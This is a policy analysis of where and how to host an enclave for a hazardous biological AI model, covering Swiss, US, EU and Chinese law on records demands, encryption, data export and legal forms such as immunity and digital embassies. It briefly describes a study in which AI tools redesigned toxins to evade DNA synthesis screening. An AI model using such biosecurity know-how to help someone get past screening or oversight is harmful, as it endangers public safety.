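A Geneva operator would have to obey Swiss orders unless its archives had immunity. Under the Swiss Criminal Procedure Code, prosecutors can order anyone who holds relevant records to hand them over, and can search the premises if the holder refuses. The holder can, on certain grounds, ask for the records to be sealed until a court decides whether prosecutors may read them. Prosecutors can also order the holder to keep the proceedings secret for a limited time.

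A separate surveillance law covers communications. Telephone and internet companies must keep metadata (who connected to whom, and when) for six months. Providers of "derived communication services", which run on top of someone else's network, generally have to hand over only the data they already have. The Federal Supreme Court put the messaging app Threema in this category in 2021. An enclave with a chat channel would probably belong there too, if the law covers it.

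In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed a revision that would make many more of these services identify their users. Proton, a Swiss email company, threatened to leave the country over it. The first added duties would apply at 5,000 users, so an enclave would have to grow fiftyfold to be affected, and enclaves already check every user's passport. The revision would matter more to the encrypted email services that scientists use to discuss their results.

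The Swiss intelligence service can tap communications and break into computers if the Federal Administrative Court and the defence minister approve. It can also search traffic on cables that cross the border and share what it learns with foreign services under certain conditions. A Kenyan scientist may have good reasons to trust Switzerland more than the United States, but Switzerland also conducts surveillance.

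### How a foreign government gets records out of Switzerland

Mutual legal assistance is the formal way for one country's prosecutors to ask another country to collect evidence. Switzerland and the United States have had a treaty on it since the 1970s. The US Justice Department sends its request to the Federal Office of Justice in Bern, which checks it and passes it to a Swiss prosecutor. The prosecutor orders the operator to produce the records and then decides whether to send them. Anyone directly affected by that decision can appeal to the Federal Criminal Court.

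Swiss authorities generally use coercive measures to obtain evidence only if the suspected act would also be a crime in Switzerland. Helping to develop biological weapons is a crime there, so a request on that ground would probably succeed. A request about a breach of American sanctions that Switzerland hasn't adopted might fail. The United States also has to accept limits on how it uses the evidence.

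A foreign government can obtain user records by asking the host country's authorities for them. In 2021, after a French request, Swiss authorities ordered Proton to record the IP address of a climate activist's account, which Proton didn't normally do, and the French police received the address.

An operator that skips this process may be committing a crime. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, and the penalty can be three years in prison. Collecting evidence for a foreign prosecutor can count as such an act. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Swiss asset manager who had given clients' files to the US Justice Department. So if an American prosecutor emails the Geneva operator to ask for the virologist's queries, the operator has to refuse and refer the request to the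 federal authorities in Bern.

### Britain and the European Union

An operator in Britain could receive orders directly from American authorities, because an agreement under the CLOUD Act lets each country's authorities send orders to the other's providers. The agreement covers services offered to the public, so there is the same doubt about whether it applies to a closed enclave. British law can also require companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they apply. Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new British users in 2025 after a government demand, and the dispute is still in the courts, according to Clubic's *Après le Royaume-Uni, les Big tech s'attaquent au Canada*.

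Since August 2026, EU prosecutors have been able to send production orders to providers in other member states, which must comply within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU that offer certain services there. A Geneva enclave with French and German users might have to appoint a representative in the EU to receive these orders, though it isn't clear that the regulation covers enclaves.

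### King v. OVH

A Canadian case suggests that foreign ownership gives a provider only limited protection against government demands for user records. In April 2024 the Canadian police obtained an order for customer details and metadata linked to four internet addresses at OVHcloud, a French cloud company with a subsidiary in Montreal. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police didn't ask for the content of any communications.

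The French company, OVH, refused. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, a 1968 French law forbids companies to give certain information to foreign authorities except through official channels, and violations carry up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000. The French government confirmed in writing that the law applied and promised to process a treaty request quickly. OVH had already preserved the data for such a request.

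In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order anyway. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a commentary by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, goes through her reasoning:

- The Canadian subsidiary had enough "possession or control", partly because it had once helped the police with an address in Germany.
- The French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, since the group had data centres there and its website presented it as one global business.
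- The French law applied but France rarely enforced it, so the risk of prosecution was minimal.
- The police could use the treaty but didn't have to.

The lawyer thinks the ruling is badly wrong. The main precedent for "virtual presence" involved Craigslist, an American website that had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVH objected from the start. He also argues that a subsidiary doesn't control its parent's files just because it passes on a request for them, just as being able to borrow your parents' tools doesn't mean you own them. The second argument seems strong, because if past help counts as control, it would be sensible for any local subsidiary to stop helping.

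OVH asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the decision, and no outcome seems to have emerged. OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that Canada had charged both companies with disobeying the order and obstructing justice. A few days later, *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) still described the prosecution as a threat and reported that the company was refusing to hand over the data. Canada had apparently obtained none of the data more than two years after the original order, although France had offered to process a treaty request within weeks.

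A small enclave in Geneva has a weaker connection with Canada than OVH does. If its only connection were a few Canadian scientists who used it, a court would need a broader reading of "virtual presence" to claim jurisdiction. The enclave could also argue more convincingly that Swiss law prevents it from complying, because Switzerland has convicted people under Article 271. But it might not be able to afford years of litigation, and a director facing Canadian charges would have to be careful about where they travelled. The operator could reduce the risk by having no foreign subsidiaries and by referring every foreign police request to the Swiss authorities in Bern, even when it wants to help.

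### One US demand and three operators

Suppose US prosecutors want six months of queries from a Brazilian user in São Paulo whom they suspect of passing vaccine-escape mutations to someone else. If the model is American and his results are export-controlled, the US government may already have his name, employer and project, because the operator needed an export licence for him.

| Operator | Who receives the demand | What prosecutors can get | Whether the user hears of it |
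|---|---|---|---|
| US company | The operator | Everything on file | Not if a court can and does order secrecy |
| Swiss operator on a US cloud | The cloud company | Readable files, or scrambled files and metadata if only the operator has the keys | Possibly not, and the operator may not hear either |
| Swiss operator on its own servers | Swiss authorities, by treaty | What Switzerland agrees to send | Possibly, once any Swiss secrecy order ends |

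**The US company** has few defences, because it holds the records and a federal court can punish it for refusing to hand them over. Moving its servers to Geneva may worsen its position, because employees who gather the files there for an American court risk breaking Article 271.

**A Swiss operator on a US cloud** is ordinarily beyond the reach of US courts, but its cloud provider is not. Justice Department guidance from 2017 favours asking the business customer first, but prosecutors who can't compel the customer have reason to go to the provider instead. The provider could probably retrieve the files from the United States without doing anything in Switzerland. The European Union's proposed assurance levels for cloud services are partly a response to this concern.

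**If the Swiss operator uses its own servers**, the prosecutors are more likely to need the treaty. They would have to explain their suspicion to Swiss officials and should expect to wait months. They would probably get the queries in the end, because both countries take suspected weapons work seriously.

US authorities could still obtain some of that operator's records. If the model's licence entitles the developer to copies of the logs to monitor for misuse, prosecutors can get those copies in Virginia. A federal court can also order a US citizen living abroad to testify or produce documents. The American who vets applicants in Geneva could receive such an order, and obeying it could be a crime in Switzerland. To avoid this, the operator could give her access only to the files she is working on.

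The Brazilian's own government doesn't need the enclave's cooperation, because it can order him to hand over whatever he took home.

### What encryption leaves exposed

If only the Swiss operator holds the encryption keys, an order to its US cloud provider yields little except metadata. But metadata such as when someone in São Paulo connects and how much he uploads may be enough to pick him out from 100 users.

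Encryption doesn't protect the records from an order to the operator if the operator holds the keys. Canada's Bill C-22, which was before the Senate in the autumn of 2026, takes the usual approach. Clubic reports that a company would have to decrypt data only if it had supplied the encryption and could remove it, which an operator with the keys can do. If only the users held the keys, the operator couldn't read old files, but it also couldn't review them for misuse. British police can also, with permission, require a person to reveal a key, and refusing can mean prison.

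Keys also don't help while the model is running, because the processor has to work on readable data. **Confidential computing** encrypts the machine's memory so that the cloud company's staff can't read it while the model scores a sequence. The customer can also check remotely that the machine is running the approved program. Chavez considers the technique promising for running models but not yet a complete answer. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from such machines by attaching fairly cheap equipment to the memory, and a cloud company has the physical access needed to do the same. The operator also has to trust the chip makers, most of which are American.

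Confidential computing is most useful to the Swiss operator on a US cloud, since it helps protect data from the cloud supplier. It can't hide the results from the enclave's staff, because someone has to read them before release.

### What short retention and split custody leave exposed

If the Brazilian user runs ten queries every working day, deleting queries after 30 days leaves about 210 on file, compared with about 2,500 after a year without deletion. This large reduction costs almost nothing. But the operator would be unable to give six months of queries to the prosecutors, or to a safety team that could reasonably ask for the same records.

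Governments and courts can also stop the deletion:

- Under the Stored Communications Act, US officials can require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the demand once, before they have a warrant.
- In May 2025 a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times was suing it over copyright.
- Canada's bill would let the government make some providers keep metadata for up to six months.
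- As the Proton case showed, an authority can order a provider to start recording something it never kept.

Export law also limits deletion, because the EAR require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. If the Brazilian's table is a controlled export, the operator can't delete all trace of it after 30 days. It could probably delete the queries that led to nothing and keep the licence papers, a record of what he received, and any session that a reviewer had flagged.

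**Split custody** divides the records between organisations in different countries. The Brazilian's institute could keep his passport details, for example, while the operator logs his queries under a code number. Or the operator could encrypt old logs and split the key into three shares, held in Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore, so that opening the logs takes any two of them. A court with power over only one custodian would get nothing readable.

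A code number is weak protection in a small field. Few people in Brazil work on any one rare virus, so an investigator who reads the queries may be able to guess the researcher's name. If the operator's contract also entitles it to call in the custodians' shares, a court may treat the logs as within the operator's control and order it to call them in. The custodians therefore need the right to refuse, but then the operator can't be certain that they will cooperate when it suspects an attack itself. Somebody would have to decide in advance how quickly two custodians must respond in an emergency, and whether a suspicious pattern in the operator's most recent 30 days of logs is enough to make them open the rest.

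## Checking whether researchers may bring their data to the host country

Privacy law generally does not apply to the protein sequence and list of mutations that the virologist in Nairobi uploads. Other applicants will need to upload information about people, such as a clinician studying why a vaccine failed in some patients, who has to link each patient's virus to that patient's age, illness, antibodies and perhaps genes. The country this information comes from may forbid its export, and other rules may bar some of the enclave's users from seeing it.

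### What is in the upload

| Upload | Rules that may apply |
|---|---|
| Human genomes and patient records | Privacy law, Chinese rules on human genetic resources, the US bulk data rule, and NIH limits if the data came from NIH |
| Pathogen sequences with patient details | Privacy law, because of the patient details; the US bulk data rule if there are enough patients |
| Pathogen sequences alone | Usually no privacy law, but export controls may still apply |
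| Data that a state has marked as sensitive | That state's own rules, whether or not the data concern people |

Privacy law doesn't generally cover data about viruses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only information about an identified or identifiable person. The US Department of Justice's bulk data rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), also excludes data that don't relate to an individual, as well as pathogen data embedded in human datasets. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) notes that the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess dangerous pathogens, not who may read their sequences. So unless export controls apply, data in the top Biosecurity Data Levels may face fewer obstacles at the border than a list of patients' birth dates.

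Viral data can contain personal data by accident. Laboratories often sequence a virus from a swab or a blood sample, and the raw files include fragments of the patient's DNA unless somebody filters them out. In a small outbreak, a viral sequence labelled with a village and a date may also be enough to identify the patient.

States sometimes restrict pathogen data for reasons other than privacy. In January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the new coronavirus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the genome on 11 January, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Brazil's 2015 biodiversity law covers genetic information from microbes found in the country, so Brazilian applicants may have to register their projects before a foreign enclave uses their sequences.

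### China's rules on genetic resources and outbound data

China has two sets of rules, and one upload can fall under both.

The first set is the Regulations on the Management of Human Genetic Resources, in force since 2019. Foreign organisations may not collect Chinese genetic material in China or send it abroad themselves. They need a Chinese partner and, for most research, an approved joint project. A Chinese institution that gives human genetic information to a foreign body, or makes it available to one, must first notify the National Health Commission and deposit a copy. It needn't do this separately if an approved project's contract already provides for the sharing. Sharing genomes or exomes (the protein-coding part of the genome) from more than 500 people also requires a security review, as does sharing any amount of data from important family lines or certain regions. The 2023 implementing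 rules exclude clinical records, medical images and protein data, so much of what a hospital holds doesn't count as a genetic resource.

The second set covers personal data and what Chinese law calls "important data". The current thresholds date from March 2024:

- For any important data, or for sensitive data on 10,000 or more people since 1 January of that year, the exporter needs a government security assessment.
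- For sensitive data on fewer people, it needs a standard contract with the foreign recipient or a certification.
- For data from academic cooperation that are neither personal nor important, it needs none of these.

Chinese law treats health data as sensitive, so even one patient's record requires a contract. Replacing names with codes doesn't change this, because the law exempts only data that nobody can trace back to a person. An institution that the authorities have classed as critical infrastructure, which might include a large hospital, generally needs the assessment for any personal data.

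"Important data" is the least predictable category. An exporter may assume its data aren't important until the authorities tell it otherwise or publish a list, but in an outbreak the authorities could do either overnight.

When explaining its own rule, the Department of Justice said that Chinese law restricts data exports by default, while American law allows them by default. This description seems fair for patient data, although a rival government isn't the most reliable source and the 2024 thresholds relaxed the Chinese system considerably.

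### The US bulk data rule and the NIH ban

The US rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025. It bans or restricts certain deals that would give "countries of concern" access to Americans' personal data in bulk. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* calls the programme "effectively export controls" for that data. The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", who include people living mainly in those countries and employees of organisations based there.

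What counts as bulk depends on the type of data:

| Data | Bulk means data on |
|---|---|
| Human genomes, or any part of them | More than 100 Americans |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as proteins or gene activity | More than 1,000 Americans |
| Health records | More than 10,000 Americans |

"Americans" here includes green card holders and anyone in the United States, because the rule counts them too. If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The count covers twelve months of dealings between the same two parties, so two uploads of 60 genomes add up to 120. Coded, anonymised and encrypted data all count.

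The department defends the low threshold for genomes by noting that if 50 American institutions each gave the same recipient 99 genomes, the recipient would have nearly 5,000. The threshold doesn't seem to have changed since. eCFR still listed Part 202 in July 2026, and Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* still gives its researchers thresholds of 100 and 1,000.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has a simpler rule for its own databases. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) bars institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access data, regardless of how many people the data cover. The ban also ended projects already under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that NIH also restricts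 the use of these data for generative AI models, so a user who wants to retrain the enclave's model on NIH data needs to check those restrictions separately.

Neither rule depends on citizenship, unlike the US deemed export rule. A Chinese scientist who lives in Geneva and works for its university is ordinarily outside both. But if a university in Beijing still employs her while she is on leave, she is a covered person under the Justice Department's rule.

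### EU and Swiss rules on transfers

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, even data on a single patient. The transfer is allowed only if the European Commission has issued an "adequacy" decision for the destination, if the parties adopt safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, or if a narrow exception such as explicit consent applies. Genetic and health data need a further legal justification for any use.

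The EU has an adequacy decision for Switzerland, so a French clinician could upload 40 patient records to an enclave in Geneva without any transfer paperwork. Its decision for the United States covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which a company can do but most American universities and charities can't. To use an enclave in Virginia, the clinician would have to check that the operator is on the framework's list, or sign contractual clauses and assess whether American surveillance law undermines them. This is one of the few tests on which Geneva is clearly better than Virginia, and it could matter to many of the 35 applicants from other Australia Group countries.

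The Swiss Data Protection Act works in much the same way. Its list of approved countries includes the EU members and, since September 2024, the United States, but only for certified companies. China and Kenya are not on the list. The Swiss Human Research Act also requires a person's informed consent before their genetic data go abroad for research.

Giving someone abroad access to a file can count as a data transfer even if the file never moves. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data without adequate protection. So if the eight Chinese users can see the French clinician's records, somebody has to justify a transfer to China.

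| Rules | Smallest upload that triggers them | Does remote viewing count? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese genetic resources | One person's genetic data | Yes, if a foreign body may use the data |
| Chinese outbound data | One health record, or any important data | Yes |
| US bulk data rule | 101 Americans' genomes | Yes |
| NIH ban | One controlled-access record | Yes, since the ban is on access |
| GDPR | One person's data | Yes, if the viewer belongs to a separate organisation |
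| Swiss Data Protection Act | One person's data | Yes, because making data accessible is disclosure |

### A Chinese hospital with 400 patients

Suppose a hospital in Wuhan has sequenced a virus from 400 people and wants to know whether the mutations that the model scores as dangerous occurred in the sickest patients. Its file identifies each patient by a code number and contains the viral genome and the patient's age, vaccination history and outcome. The hospital has filtered out all human DNA.

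The genetic resource rules probably don't apply, because viral genomes aren't human and the rest is clinical data. If the hospital added data on the patients' immune genes, it would have to notify the National Health Commission and probably get approval for a joint project. A security review would be unlikely, since 400 people is below the threshold for one.

The outbound data rules apply. With 400 patients, the hospital needs a contract rather than an assessment, unless officials have marked the data as important or the hospital as critical infrastructure. It must also get each patient's separate consent and file the contract with the provincial internet regulator. The contract requires the foreign operator to answer that regulator's questions and to report foreign government demands for the data. Secrecy orders may prevent an operator in either Virginia or Geneva from reporting such demands.

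Neither host country makes it difficult to bring the file in. The US bulk data rule protects Americans' data, and this file contains none. Switzerland doesn't restrict personal data coming into the country, but sending the individual records back to China would count as a disclosure abroad.

Chinese officials decide whether the data may leave, and American or Swiss officials decide whether the results may go back. With the American model, the hospital probably couldn't get its results back from either country, because it is unlikely to get a US export licence. With a Swiss model it has a chance, but both governments would still have to agree.

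### A dataset on 150 Americans

In the second case, one of the American applicants uploads data on 150 American patients, and the operator opens the dataset to the eight Chinese users. All eight users live and work in China, so they are covered persons.

| What the dataset contains | Threshold | 150 Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Viral genomes only | None | Outside the rule |
| Clinical records | More than 10,000 | Below |
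| Protein data | More than 1,000 | Below |
| Human genomes | More than 100 | Above |
| Human genomes and clinical records | More than 100 | Above |

If the dataset includes the patients' genomes, or even just a few of their immune genes, it is bulk data. Under the rule, users who can view the data on a cloud platform have access to it, even if they can't download anything. The Department of Justice also disregards security measures when it decides whether somebody has access.

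Payment may matter more than security. For genomes, the ban applies only to certain kinds of deal, such as selling data, licensing access to them, or employing somebody who will see them. In one of the department's examples, an American researcher shares bulk genetic data with a colleague in a country of concern while they write a paper together. The ban doesn't apply because neither pays the other. In another example, an American organisation sells annual memberships that include access to its database, and selling one to a covered person is illegal. An enclave that charges the Chinese users' institutes a fee is much more like the second example. One that charges nothing is closer to the first, although admitting eight scientists to a platform isn't quite the same as writing a paper with one of them. The ban would also apply if a Chinese university gave a grant on condition that it receives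 the data.

The problem remains if the dataset moves to Geneva. An American who sells or licenses bulk data to a Swiss operator must make the operator promise not to pass the data on to covered persons in a similar deal, and must report any suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. An American manager at the Swiss operator may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American company. Inviting the eight users to Virginia so that they can take the data home would count as evasion.

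The rule exempts work under a federal grant, but only if the grant covers the sharing itself. A grant that paid only for the sequencing machine isn't enough. The rule also exempts transactions that two World Health Organization influenza schemes require or authorise, but this doesn't cover work on Rift Valley fever. Otherwise, the operator can apply for a licence, which the department tries to decide within 45 days, or ask for an advisory opinion, which it tries to give within 30.

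None of these arguments helps if the genomes came from a controlled NIH database. The ban then applies even to a single American's genome, and even if the enclave is free.

### Ways to work without moving the data

**Removing the human data** is the simplest solution. The virologist would lose nothing, because the model needs only her viral sequences. The clinician with 150 patients could delete their genomes and keep the clinical records, which are far below the threshold for such records, but she could no longer ask whether a patient's immune genes explain a vaccine failure. She could instead drop 50 patients, since the genome threshold is "more than 100". Her margins of error would then be about a fifth wider, and she could share no more genomes with the same users that year. She would lose less by hiding the dataset from the eight Chinese users and leaving it open to her American colleagues.

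**Sending the analysis to the data** works well for ordinary medical research. Judd cites the NIH programme All of Us, which has enrolled more than 750,000 people and lets researchers analyse individual records only inside its own cloud workbench. In a biological enclave, however, the analysis includes the hazardous model, and sending that model to Wuhan would defeat the purpose of the enclave. Federated learning lets institutions train a shared model without pooling their raw data, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it requires mutual trust, compatible systems and agreed oversight.

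It would be more practical to split the work. The hospital's 400 viral genomes might contain only 60 distinct mutations in the protein of interest. The hospital could upload those 60 without any patient details, receive 60 scores, and match them to its patients at home. This removes the privacy problem. It also removes most of the Chinese paperwork, unless officials have marked the mutations themselves as important data. But the scores then have to leave the enclave, whereas if the matching took place inside, the operator could release just a summary, for example that high-scoring mutations were twice as common among patients in intensive care. Splitting the work therefore puts more hazardous information into circulation and makes the export licence harder to get.

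**A second site** in the country that holds the data would keep both the data and the model under supervision. It would need its own machines, staff and result checkers, and it would give another government the power to seize the weights. A site in France might be justified if several hospitals there refused to let records leave the EU. A site in China would need an American export licence for an American model, and the US is even less likely to grant that than a licence for a table of scores.

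The operator should check whether an applicant can bring her data before it spends months on her export licence. Suppose the enclave in Geneva runs a Swiss model, and SECO grants a licence to the virologist at the Wuhan hospital. If Chinese officials then classify her outbreak data as important and refuse to let the data leave China, she can log in but can only score public sequences, which may come from last year's strain. She couldn't answer her question that way, and another host country wouldn't help, because her own government is blocking the data.

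## Siting the enclave in Switzerland: a foundation, an international organisation or a digital embassy

Nobody seems to have published a plan for a biological AI enclave in Switzerland. The nearest things are a Geneva foundation that vets scientists who ask for hazardous data, a network of secure computers for Swiss medical research, and a Swiss state secretary's offer to host other countries' servers under those countries' laws.

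The people who might propose an enclave already talk to each other. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) grew out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, who held some of their meetings in Geneva. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and St Petersburg State University. It recommends that governments consider limiting open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and that they explore international agreements and institutions. But most of the 20 recommendations concern national policy, and none is for a shared enclave or a neutral host.

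Anyone who wants to build in Geneva could set up the operator as an ordinary foundation, as an organisation with immunity from Swiss courts and police, or as a digital embassy. A digital embassy is a set of servers that a treaty or statute protects from the host country's authorities or places under another country's law. The choice affects who can open the virologist's file, but American export rules still apply to an American model in Geneva, whoever runs it.

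### An ordinary foundation

A Swiss foundation is money set aside for a fixed purpose, with a board but no members or shareholders. To set one up, the founder signs a deed before a notary and enters the foundation in the commercial register, which usually takes months. A public supervisor checks that the board spends the money on the stated purpose.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a recent example. NTI launched it on 15 February 2024 as an independent organisation to be based in Geneva (NTI 2024). It became a foundation about four months later, in June, if the date in Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)* is right. Its director worked as a consultant to NTI until IBBIS became a legal entity.

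IBBIS controls access to the restricted data and code from a Microsoft study that appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins such as ricin so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software no longer recognised them. They worked with the companies and others to fix the software before publishing anything. Even so, the full methods could have helped someone evade screening, so Microsoft gave the sensitive parts to IBBIS. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how a scientist can get them:

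- She tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants the material for.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
- She signs a usage agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.
- She receives material from one of several tiers, which run from low-risk summaries to the critical software.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. Other trusted organisations would take over if IBBIS had to close.

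The scheme is good evidence that a large American company and a leading journal will trust a Geneva foundation to decide who is a legitimate scientist, but much weaker evidence that a foundation could run an enclave. IBBIS makes its main decision before the scientist gets the files, and then relies largely on her to keep her promise. An enclave operator has to keep making decisions for as long as the scientist uses the enclave. If each of the 100 applicants took out one set of results a week, the operator would decide on 100 admissions and then check about 5,000 sets of results a year. At half an hour each, the checks would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one full-time specialist can do.

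An enclave would also need information that IBBIS doesn't seem to require from its applicants. To apply the US export rules to an American model, the operator must know each user's nationality and residence, as well as her employer and purpose. Planning for a successor would be harder too, because if the foundation closed and passed an American model to an institute in a third country, the transfer would be a re-export.

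The foundation wouldn't have to own the machines. SPHN's *BioMedIT strengthens Europe’s blueprint for secure cross‑border sharing of sensitive data* (2026) describes a national network of trusted research environments at ETH Zurich and the universities of Basel and Lausanne. BioMedIT has over 1,000 registered users, takes data from 47 institutions and has hosted more than 120 projects, some of them international. An enclave with 100 users would be small by comparison. Switzerland therefore has plenty of people who know how to run such a system, but they are used to protecting patients' privacy and would need different training to recognise a dangerous table of mutations.

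The main benefit of a foundation for users is that it has no American parent company that a US judge could give orders to. It offers no special protection from Swiss authorities, who can search its offices and collect evidence for other countries. A Swiss foundation can also have American backers, which may make it less independent. An American non-profit launched IBBIS, and an American company endowed its access scheme. This backing needn't influence the committee's decisions, but a Chinese institute might reasonably ask who funds the scheme.

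### An organisation with immunity

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) allows the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to grant international bodies immunity. The inviolability of archives is the privilege that matters most to an enclave's users. If the operator had it, Swiss police couldn't seize the disks, and prosecutors couldn't order the operator to hand over a virologist's queries, whether for a Swiss case or at another country's request.

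The government can also protect the premises, exempt the organisation from taxes and lawsuits, and free its foreign staff from the usual entry and residence rules. The staff exemption would make it easier to bring the Brazilian biochemist to Geneva to check results.

The organisation can show its inviolable files to anyone it likes, and it can also waive immunity. The Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) explains that staff have immunity so that the organisation can do its work, not for their personal benefit. If an employee sold a list of vaccine-escape mutations, the director could waive the employee's immunity and let Swiss prosecutors bring charges. Agreements between Switzerland and international organisations commonly require a waiver when immunity would obstruct justice, but the organisation still makes the decision. If the suspect is the director, the board needs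 the power to decide whether to waive immunity.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, has immunity because governments created it by treaty. UNESCO took up the idea of a European laboratory in 1950, twelve states signed the treaty in 1953, and CERN and the Swiss government concluded their agreement in 1955. An enclave could gain immunity the same way, but several governments would first have to agree on who pays and whose scientists may use it.

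Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, is a closer precedent. It started in 2000 as a partnership of governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation and vaccine makers. It later became a Swiss foundation, and in 2009 it obtained immunity through an agreement with the Federal Council. So a foundation can gain immunity after it is set up, but it helps to have governments on the board and to have worked with them for years, as Gavi had.

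Most organisations can't get immunity. A beneficiary must be non-profit, have purposes of "international utility", work in the field of international relations and be of special interest to Switzerland. The non-profit requirement rules out the Virginia company. The Act also expressly excludes international non-governmental organisations, though they can get subsidies, tax relief and simpler hiring of foreigners. IBBIS as it stands would probably count as one of these.

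| Category | What it needs | How an enclave might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation | In practice, a treaty between states | Governments found it, as with CERN |
| International institution | A structure and functions like those of an intergovernmental organisation, and recognition by states | Governments sit on the board and endorse it, as with Gavi |
| Quasi-governmental organisation | Mostly states or public bodies as members, a similar structure, and work in at least two countries | Public universities and national laboratories run it together |
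| Body set up under a treaty | A treaty that gives it tasks | The members of the Biological Weapons Convention create it |
| "Other international body" | Close work with states or international organisations on their normal tasks, a key role and wide recognition | It earns an exception after some years |

The quasi-governmental category is worth considering because a quasi-governmental organisation's members can be "organisations governed by public law", as many European universities are. If most of the enclave's members were public universities and national laboratories, it might qualify without a treaty, though it would still need a structure like an intergovernmental organisation's. Under the ordinance, the Swiss Federal Council gives such bodies inviolable archives and some tax relief, which is most of what the enclave's users need.

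To become an international institution, the enclave would need formal recognition. States could name it in a treaty or in a policy document they agree on together, or an intergovernmental organisation could pass a resolution recognising it. A summit declaration might count as a policy document. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that Switzerland wanted to host the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, which would be an obvious place to seek such a declaration. The enclave would also have to do something that governments or intergovernmental organisations normally do. Scoring proteins for vaccine designers doesn't obviously qualify, but controlling access to hazardous knowledge on behalf of several states might.

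Swiss immunity doesn't bind American judges or suppliers. The International Criminal Court has immunity in the Netherlands, but that didn't protect its prosecutor's email account when the United States imposed sanctions on him. An operator with immunity must still follow Swiss export rules. Immunity mainly makes those rules harder to enforce, because the government would have to negotiate or threaten to withdraw the operator's privileges, whereas it could prosecute a foundation.

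### A digital embassy

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces digital embassies to Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. In 2017, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep government data and essential registries in a protected facility there, so that the state could keep working if its own systems failed. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

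These agreements protect a state's own data. Two Gulf countries have gone further and offer foreign law to a wider group of customers.

A statute in Bahrain allows foreign countries' laws to apply to designated cloud environments there. The Forum notes that a statute is quicker to put in place than a treaty between two states, although individual cloud providers still have to approve each case.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law describes three kinds of hub. A private hub is a dedicated site that operates only under the guest country's law. An extended hub is an area where an operator or its customers can run their work under that law. A virtual hub is a shared environment where foreign work stays under a foreign state's legal authority. Some hubs would require an agreement with the guest government, and others would need a regulator's approval.

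A private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement. An enclave with users from many countries is more like an extended or virtual hub, because its operator is not a government and does not own all the data.

That difference is the digital embassy's main weakness as a model for an enclave. A digital embassy replaces the host's law with another state's, and someone has to choose which state. If the United States were the guest, the virologist's file would be back under American law even though it was stored in Geneva. If Kenya were the guest, the Kenyan government might be able to demand the files of all 100 users. Each user's records could instead come under her own country's law, as in a virtual hub, but a scientist who fears her own government would then be worse off than with an ordinary Swiss foundation. A group of states could agree on common rules for the records, but that would involve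 most of the work of founding an international organisation.

The Forum's paper includes a framework for such agreements, which the Forum wrote with governments and companies. Countries can use it as a starting point for negotiations, but it isn't a treaty and doesn't bind anyone. Some of its suggestions would suit an enclave under any legal form. It suggests that operators log every request for data, whether from the host state or anyone else, and that an independent body, such as a joint commission, regularly review audit results. The framework would also protect guests if the host's own demand for computing surges. This matters in a pandemic, because Swiss scientists would then want the same processors as the virologist.

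Switzerland has offered itself as a host. At Davos on 20 January 2026, State Secretary Alexandre Fasel compared the planned framework for digital embassies to a "Vienna Convention", after the treaty that protects ordinary embassies (Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026)). He expected countries to compete for this business and listed Switzerland's advantages as its neutrality, stability, data capabilities and science. He was promoting his country, and he addressed the offer to states rather than to a company or a foundation, but it would still give an enclave's founders a reason to ask the Swiss government for a meeting.

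An agreement might not come quickly. The Forum planned to consult for 12 months after publishing its draft, which takes the process into 2027. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, complained that without an accepted framework, investors could spend a year or two settling the details of an arrangement.

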